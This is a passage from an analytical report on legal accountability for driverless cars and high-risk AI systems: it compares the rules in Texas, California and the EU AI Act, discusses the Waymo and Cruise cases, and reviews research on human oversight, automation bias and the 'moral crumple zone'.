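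The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the driving system itself the operator, where Texas previously treated the system's owner as the operator. Any traffic ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds it. Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed this authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver.

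Texas's authorisation for driverless cars is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, and the statute requires the department to approve any complete application. Private owners do not need one. If a private owner's driverless car runs a red light while she is asleep at home, she gets the ticket, though she cannot change how the car drives. Britain would instead pursue the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), which makes more sense.

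Texas can also take away a company's authorisation, and it can do so more quickly for outdated documents than for unsafe driving. If a company fails to update its documents, the department may suspend it immediately. If its cars are unsafe, the department must first show that they have caused serious bodily injury or are likely to. It must then give the company time to fix the problem, and the company can ask for a review before any suspension starts. The company can afterwards demand a hearing, and it automatically gets its authorisation back if no hearing takes place within 60 days of the final decision.

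### The San Bruno stop

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They had to let it go without a ticket, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. California law defined the operator of an empty car as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage", but that did not give the officers a licensed driver to cite.

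Robotaxi companies were already getting parking tickets. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. They cost the company $957,008, or about $115 each. The fines did not obviously improve Waymo's parking, since it got almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, although its fleet may have grown.

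A May 2024 draft of California's *AB1777* would have had police cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's moving violation. The final law instead created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which carries no fine.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company employee at the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it urgent because the car endangered someone. The manufacturer can dispute the violation. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

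Critics complained that the law did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report it, according to Land Line. The DMV's rules partly address this, since a company that misses the reporting deadline can now lose its permit. But the DMV still relies on the company to pass on notices about its own cars. It would be safer for the police to send the DMV a copy.

It is unclear how often police have used these notices. Press reports on the DMV's biggest action against Waymo since July 2026 do not mention any.

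| Question | Arizona | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Whoever files the statement | The vehicle's owner, or the holder of the authorisation | The manufacturer |
| For what? | Traffic violations | Traffic violations and, for a commercial service, unsafe operation | Traffic violations, safety and emergency response |
| With what power over the car? | Depends on who files | Often a lot for a fleet company, very little for a private owner | Can change the software and redirect the fleet |
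| At what risk? | Tickets and other penalties | Tickets, and loss of the authorisation | Limits on the permit, or loss of it |

California defines the manufacturer as whoever builds a car with the driving system in it or installs the system later. Waymo therefore counts as the manufacturer of cars that another company built, so the company that can correct the driving is the one responsible for it.

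### Waymo's freeway ban

California's DMV used its power over permits on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

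Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May, after similar incidents, and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June. The DMV found that the cars were still entering construction zones afterward. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

This is good evidence for California's approach, which achieved much more than a traffic ticket for each car would have. The DMV acted before a car had hit a construction worker, and it did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the California order did not apply.

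### The Cruise case

A regulator can use a permit this way only if it knows what the cars have done. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permits after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

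Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the employees had relied on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that none of them had mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 people at Cruise already knew about it. The company also left the dragging out of its early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

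The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, Cruise has lost its permits to run a public service and to test without a human operator.

In 2024, California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. Cruise then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 to defer prosecution. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the right to operate in San Francisco almost certainly cost Cruise more.

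Prosecutors charged Cruise but no individual. Its chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other senior people, but those were not legal penalties. By contrast, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver.

#### Would a named person have told the truth?

If California had required Cruise to name one person to answer for its safety reports, with penalties like those for Britain's information offences, that person would have had a strong reason to check that the report to NHTSA included the dragging. When more than 100 people know something, each can assume that somebody else has passed it on, but the named person could not have assumed that.

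She would probably have corrected the written reports. It is less certain that she would have corrected the account given to the DMV at a meeting within a day of the crash. She might not have been in the room, might have believed that the officials had seen the whole video, or might have waited for a lawyer because she feared prosecution. Any correction would have come too late to stop the car from dragging the woman.

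A good rule would leave the accountable person little to decide. It could require her, within a day or two of an incident, to send the DMV the full video and a written account of everything the car did until it finally stopped. It could also let her correct an honest mistake later without a penalty. This would have been a small burden for Cruise, which already had the video.

### The people in the control room

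Companies have disclosed little about the staff who help driverless cars remotely. In February 2026 Waymo told a US Senate committee that some of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines. It then told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly half of them abroad. Waymo's fleet had around 3,000 cars, or more than 40 for each assistant on duty. Waymo said the assistants respond to a car's requests for information and suggest what it could do, while the car remains in control of the driving.

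That may be enough on a normal day, when most cars need no help, but a power cut can stop hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025, one reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymos in San Francisco, and emergency crews waited up to 53 minutes when they tried to reach robotaxi companies, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that night, each had more than 20 stopped cars to handle.

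This incident is better evidence about remote supervision at scale than anything yet available from Britain, Germany or Japan. A limit on the number of cars per supervisor would help only if it accounted for failures that affect the whole fleet.

California has since required a remote human operator to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, under a law reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the crew move it, or make it move as they direct. These powers resemble those of Germany's technical supervisor, but the duties belong to the manufacturer, and nobody has to tell the public who the operator is. New rules also set training and licensing standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*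 (2026).

Cortese wanted to go further and have the state control how many cars each remote operator monitors. He argued in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that the operator is the nearest human when a car has no driver. An early version of his bill required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, according to the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Under that ratio, Waymo would have needed more than 330 people on duty for Los Angeles alone. The Reason Foundation objected that a fixed ratio does not account for how often cars request help.

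The objection is fair, since a company whose cars rarely get stuck should need fewer staff. But average demand is a poor guide to how many staff a blackout requires. A better rule would set a maximum waiting time, even during a blackout, and let the company decide how many people it needs to meet that limit.

Cortese's summary of the final bill does not list a ratio. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the governor has signed the bill, which will take effect in July 2028. Companies will have to send someone to help at the scene, and will face penalties if a car obstructs an emergency response for more than 30 minutes. Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold an American licence. Waymo could apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines if they only give advice.

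### Did the simpler law bring the cars?

The best argument for the American approach is that a large driverless service has grown under it. Waymo said it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County by late 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Germany wrote its detailed rules first, and nearly five years later no vehicle there had the necessary permit. Legislators who design a role before the vehicles exist may get the details wrong, and companies may go elsewhere.

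But the law is only one possible reason. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, is American and backed by Alphabet, and it would probably have started near its own engineers under almost any reasonable rules. California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, and to write a detailed safety case before they can offer a commercial service, while Texas requires little more than signed statements and an emergency plan. Waymo has still grown quickly in California, so strict rules do not seem to be what keeps driverless cars off the road.

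A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles fell. Neither figure shows how the permit system affected safety.

The American approach has been weakest on problems that a special accountable role would have helped to solve. California allowed driverless cars on its streets years before police had a way to cite their moving violations, whereas Britain decided who would answer for such violations before authorising any driverless cars. The three states' rules on driverless cars also require insurance but don't make the insurer pay an injured person automatically, so that person may still have to prove that someone was at fault or that the car was defective.

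In California, the manufacturer already has most of the duties that Britain's ASDE will have, and a regulator actively supervises it. The state could require a named person to answer for safety reports and require insurers to pay claims automatically, without redesigning the rest of its system. Texas and Arizona have more to change, because they can ticket someone who has no control over the software.

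## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who oversee a system?

The EU AI Act will require companies to appoint people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not hold those people responsible for what the systems do. Fines fall on the company that supplies the system and the company that uses it. Lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026, and these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

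Driverless cars are largely outside these rules. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), motor vehicles come under separate EU legislation, so Germany's technical supervisor is not one of the Act's overseers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes marking exams, scoring people's credit and sorting job applications. Under the Act, the provider is the body that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the body that uses it.

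### What the provider must build

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppose a haulage company buys software that ranks applicants for its office jobs and asks its recruitment manager to oversee it. The software must let her do five things. The Act does not prescribe particular features, so the right-hand column gives one possible way to provide each.

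| What the overseer must be able to do | What the hiring software might offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | A warning that it is less accurate for foreign qualifications |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output | A setting that hides the score until she has read the application |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 80 means |
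| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to move a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A button that halts automatic rejection emails |

The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build safeguards into the software, specify steps for the employer to take, or do both. But if the software doesn't explain its scores, the manager can't interpret them correctly, even if the provider writes in the manual that a trained person should review every ranking.

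### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, or identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be.

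If a stadium lawfully used such a system to find banned fans, two staff members would each have to compare a man's face with the stored photograph before anyone turned him away. "Separately" presumably means that the second cannot just sign off on the first one's answer. Matthias's objection to giving every machine its own expert is weak here, because the two people check only the matches, not the thousands of other faces the cameras scan.

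EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception weakens the rule where people need it most. Police still cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, though one officer's confirmation might satisfy that requirement.

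### A company buys a hiring tool

The haulage company must first work out whether the high-risk rules apply. It cannot avoid them by letting a human make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), by the lawyers Nance and Evans, quotes the European Commission's draft guidance, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Software that ranks candidates is high-risk, but a tool that only schedules interviews or extracts details from CVs may be exempt. If the company used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it could itself become the provider, with much heavier duties.

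The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the company to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The recruitment manager would be a sensible choice if she understands the software and can overrule it. A junior assistant who needs permission to change the shortlist would not have enough authority. Unlike Germany's rules for its technical supervisor, the Act doesn't require a particular degree. Article 26 also doesn't require the company to tell the regulator or the applicants who the overseer is, so a rejected applicant can easily identify the company but not the person who was supposed to check the ranking.

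A manager who oversees hiring software needs the provider's instructions, training on the software and enough time. Article 26 does not define the "support" she must have or limit how many decisions one person may oversee. If 600 people apply and she has four hours, she can spend 24 seconds on each application. The company must also ensure that any data it feeds into the software, such as records of past hires, is relevant and sufficiently representative.

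Before using the tool on its own staff, for example to fill a post internally, the company must inform them and their representatives. It must also tell outside applicants.

The company must monitor the tool in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous or threaten people's fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the tool. It must also report serious incidents immediately, including breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Systematically marking down women would presumably count as such a breach. These duties belong to the company, so if the manager can't suspend the tool herself, she needs a quick way to reach somebody who can.

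The company must keep the automatic logs it controls from the tool for at least six months. Article 26 does not require the manager to record why she accepted or changed a ranking, but the company should ask her to. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, which would be hard to give from software logs alone. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser to such companies, warns that many of them think this is the vendor's job.

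### Overseeing and being accountable

The Act's penalties apply to "operators", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The term covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not an employee who oversees a system. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the design requirements, including those on oversight, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A provider therefore risks a fine if its software cannot be overridden, as does a deployer that fails to appoint a competent overseer.

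The maximum fine for either is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. If the haulage company had a turnover of 40 million euros, its maximum fine would be 1.2 million euros.

The EU AI Act requires little of the overseer herself. Article 14 sets out for the provider what she must be able to do, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint and support her, but neither places a duty on her. If she approves every ranking without looking at it, she may have broken her employment contract, but she has not infringed the Act. The company deploying the system may have, if the provider's instructions called for a proper review. Legally, she is a safeguard, and the company is responsible for whether that safeguard is adequate.

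One person can be both overseer and deployer. For example, a self-employed dentist who uses the tool to choose a receptionist could be fined, but only as the deployer.

It is fair not to hold the recruitment manager personally accountable, since her employer chose the software and decided how many applications she had to check. The Act's weakness is that it does not require a named senior person to be accountable either. When regulators set a fine, they must consider the organisational measures the company took. A company could cite the manager's training as one of those measures even if it gave her only 24 seconds per applicant. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence of her workload as well as her training.

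Public bodies may face no fines at all, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine them. If a country exempts public bodies, a council there could appoint nobody to oversee its benefits software without risking a fine under the Act.

#### How national law could reach the overseer

The Act does not protect the overseer from other laws. Her employer could discipline or dismiss her for ignoring an obvious fault. National employment law would determine whether the employer could also make her repay a fine, and it often limits what a company can recover from a careless employee.

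The Act's remedies for individuals are a complaint to the regulator and an explanation, so a rejected applicant who wanted compensation would need to use other laws. He would probably sue the company for discrimination rather than the manager, since the company made the decision and has more money. A personal claim against an overseer is more plausible when someone is physically hurt. Suppose a nurse oversees software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and she ignores a clear warning that it has failed. If a patient dies, his family might sue her as well as the hospital, and in some countries prosecutors might consider a charge of negligent killing.

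In such a case, the records that the Act encourages could count against the nurse if they show she had learned to recognise the fault, or help her if they show she was watching 40 patients at once. EU whistleblower law also covers reports of breaches of the Act, so an overseer who tells the regulator that she has no time to do the job should have some protection from retaliation.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

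The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI changes from the rest and fast-tracked them to meet the August deadline. The AI changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

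| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty on AI literacy, which the Omnibus has since relaxed |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A private company may never have to comply with the high-risk rules for a system already on the market before the relevant start date, because the rules cover such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system marketed before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European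 Parliament, warned that this gives companies an incentive to release risky systems before the deadline.

There is a reasonable case for sparing providers the cost of redesigning old software. The case for exempting deployers is much weaker, because an employer can appoint a competent manager and give her enough time without changing the software. Lawmakers could have exempted older systems from Article 14 and still applied Article 26 to everyone who uses them.

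#### AI literacy

The Act also imposes a duty on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and the Act states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

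The change does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. If the recruitment manager takes a course and learns nothing, the haulage company may have met its literacy duty, but from December 2027 it would still breach Article 26, which requires her to be competent.

#### Missing guidance

Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the reason for the delay was to give companies standards and guidelines before they have to comply (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Little on oversight has been published so far. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only which systems count as high-risk,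 and that guidance on how to comply is to follow. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline for them.

Technical standards matter even more to providers, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. By May 2026 three draft standards had reached public consultation, according to Data Protection Report, and none was about human oversight. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards bodies work. For now, companies can consult the *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

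The Commission originally wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether the standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the haulage company will have to appoint a competent overseer in December 2027 even if there is still no official explanation of what "necessary support" means. Fixed dates are still the better choice, because a start date tied to the standards would have given companies that wanted to postpone the rules a reason to slow the standards down.

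## Can a named overseer control the system well enough to answer for it?

An overseer can fairly answer for a system only if she can notice its mistakes, has time to react and has the power to change the outcome. Many overseers lack at least one of these. In a large European experiment, recruiters and bankers could reject any recommendation from a biased AI system, but their choices still shifted toward its bias. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the woman at the wheel had several seconds to brake but was looking at her phone.

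### Why control matters

Suppose a bank makes a loan officer answerable for software that screens loan applications, but shows her only the applications the software approves. She cannot find the people it wrongly refused. If the bank disciplines her for those refusals, it punishes her for something she could not have prevented. The punishment also does nothing for later applicants, because the officer still could not act differently. The bank might even be slower to fix the software, since it already has someone to blame.

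Baum and colleagues would reply that the loan officer could have exercised control earlier, by setting rules for the system and inspecting its work. That is a good answer for someone who chose the system and can change or abandon it, but most overseers are employees who have to use whatever their employer bought. If the loan officer can't change the software, whether it is fair to hold her answerable depends mainly on whether she can catch its mistakes as they happen.

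### How overseers lose control

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, might lead a loan officer to approve a bad loan that the software scored highly, or to miss a forged payslip because the software raised no warning. The EU AI Act will require providers to help her stay aware of this bias, but awareness does not eliminate it.

People also find it harder to keep watching a machine as it fails less often. Someone supervising a car that makes one serious mistake a month will find that almost every time she looks away, nothing goes wrong.

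Overseers can also lose the skill they need in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Every pilot learns to recover lift by lowering the nose, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes that they monitored more than they flew.

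The plane's design made their task harder. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. More practice at flying by hand might have helped the pilots recognise the stall, but it would not have corrected the misleading alarm. Elish also points out that highly automated planes have made flying much safer overall, so the crash is a poor argument against autopilots. It does give good reason not to assume that a person with full legal authority over a machine can control it.

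### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

The best evidence on oversight of hiring and lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to simulate a job. To simulate repaying a loan, each also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

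Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers randomly gave them the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, and warned those given the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
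| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | No longer favoured women | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals did not follow the advice very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either system every time.

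Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and say that they did not observe automation bias. The professionals rejected many recommendations, which fits that description, but they still ended up favouring men because they were not rejecting the discriminatory ones in particular. A regulator who judged oversight by counting overrides would have thought these overseers were doing well.

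In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concluded that oversight by individuals is not enough. It recommended training, guidelines on overrides and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

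The experiment has limits as a test of the AI Act. Adding numbers for five minutes is not much like a job, and the participants chose applicants with advice, while some overseers review decisions that software has already made. The participants also could not suspend the system and never saw overall results by gender. The study shows that giving someone the final choice does not by itself prevent discrimination. A trained overseer who could see that the shortlist was 80% male might do better.

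People sometimes follow biased advice closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations using simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system's recommendations favored one race, they chose the favored candidates up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even by recommendations they thought were poor.

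The gap between 55% and 90% suggests that results depend heavily on the task, the people and how the advice is presented. A company therefore can't rely on a published average to predict whether its own recruitment manager will catch a biased ranking.

### Taking back the wheel

A driver overseeing an automated vehicle may need to take control quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over on a motorway when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about two and 26 seconds. They were slower, and differed more from one another, when they had been reading.

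Britain's ministers will need to allow for these differences when they set the transition period, because one based on the average driver would be too short for many people. Drivers respond faster when they know a crash is coming, so the slowest times in the simulator probably overstate the delay in an emergency. But a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether a motorcycle is beside her. A regulator should measure how long people take to regain safe control of the car, and base the period on the slower drivers.

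Designers can also avoid requiring a quick takeover. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car drives itself until something difficult happens and a person then has to step in. Level 4 vehicles avoid this problem because a remote supervisor can take her time once the vehicle has stopped, if she isn't busy with another one.

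### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Roboticists call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). If a machine can run for a time N without attention and then needs a person for a time I, the fan-out is:

(N + I) / I

Suppose a driverless car runs for 78 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes two minutes. The formula gives (78 + 2) / 2, or 40 cars per assistant. That is close to the ratio at Waymo, which had a little over 40 cars for each remote assistant on duty.

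A supervisor with 40 of these cars would have no spare time, and she would keep up only if each request arrived just as she finished the last. If requests arrive at random, some cars have to wait. Even with 20 cars, nearly half of all requests would come while she was helping another car. The wait may be acceptable for a car in a quiet lay-by, but not for one blocking an ambulance.

The calculation also assumes that cars run into problems independently of each other, so it would not have predicted how many assistants Waymo needed during the San Francisco power cut.

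The fan-out formula counts only the times a car asks for help. To catch mistakes the car doesn't notice, the supervisor would have to watch every screen continuously, and even two vehicles could be too many. It is therefore reasonable to hold a remote supervisor answerable for how she handles a request, but much less so for everything the vehicle does.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments (Green, 2021). His first objection is that people cannot do the job the policies give them. Research suggests that a caseworker will often follow bad advice from software or reject good advice, but the policies assume that she will notice the software's mistakes and correct them.

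His second objection follows from this. If the caseworker can't catch the errors, her presence makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it any better. Suppose a council wants to use unreliable software to decide which families to investigate for benefit fraud. The public might object, but much less if the council promises that a human will review every case, even though the families may be no safer. When the software accuses an innocent family, the council and the software's vendor can blame the caseworker who signed the form.

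Green proposes that before a public agency can use an algorithm, it should have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's evidence is a much stronger reason not to assume that oversight works than to conclude that it never could. Some failures have ordinary causes. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he explains that the people who review Google's Gmail account bans have tight schedules and many cases. Google could hire more reviewers. A system whose reviewers have no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one would be harder to fix.

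#### Can better oversight answer him?

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of Green's diagnosis but is more hopeful that the problems can be fixed. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this as democracies plan for fallible politicians. He wants organisations to build in checks on overseers, such as requiring them to give reasons for their decisions and sharing decisions among several people.

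Laux also distinguishes overseers who must decide before anything happens from those who correct decisions afterwards. A judge who considers a risk score before granting bail needs to form her own opinion of the case. A moderator who reviews banned accounts needs a way to find the wrong bans among thousands of right ones. Training in how to question a system's output would help the judge, but it would not help the moderator work out which bans to check.

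A recruiter overseeing software that ranks job applications needs training, time and authority for different reasons. Training can teach her that the software is less reliable for foreign qualifications, time lets her read the applications, and authority lets her change the ranking. None of these helps if the information she needs is missing, and having all three doesn't prove that she catches errors.

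An employer can test whether its overseer catches the system's errors. While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published an article calling for mandatory tests of human oversight. The haulage company from the AI Act example could slip 20 applications with known ranking errors into its recruitment manager's normal workload. If she corrected 18 of them, the company would have some evidence that she could do the job. If she corrected four, it would have to change the software, her workload or her training, or stop claiming that she was a safeguard.

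Tests of an overseer have to happen without warning and under normal conditions, because people are more careful when they know somebody is watching. Testers should also count the good recommendations she overrides. If her corrections introduce as many errors as they remove, she isn't making the decisions more accurate.

Comparing the results of people alone, software alone, and the two together would also be useful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses this design to study gender bias in recruiting at Denmark's largest job portal. A large employer could run a similar comparison on its own shortlists.

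If such tests are possible, Laux and Green disagree less than they seem to. Both want institutions to stop assuming that overseers are competent. Green's requirement to produce evidence before using the algorithm is the better rule for public agencies, because a family wrongly accused of fraud cannot switch to another agency. For a company choosing between two warehouse schedules, a test would be enough without a public vote.

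### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

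One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error.

The operators made a serious mistake, but other people had made it much more likely. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level the operators needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they got it wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began, and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

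The person nearest the machine does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The patients' pain was the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a dramatic accident, before anyone has investigated the design.

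A law that names an overseer in advance could make this worse, because the police and reporters would have that person's name long before investigators knew what went wrong. It could also help if it named a company or a manager with real power over the system, because that would direct attention away from the operator.

Elish writes about how the press and the public assign blame, mostly in the United States, and does not try to settle who should be legally liable. The people in her examples contributed to the accidents, so a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. The term means that the person carries more of the blame than their share of the control would justify.

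### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, carried one safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

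| Before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
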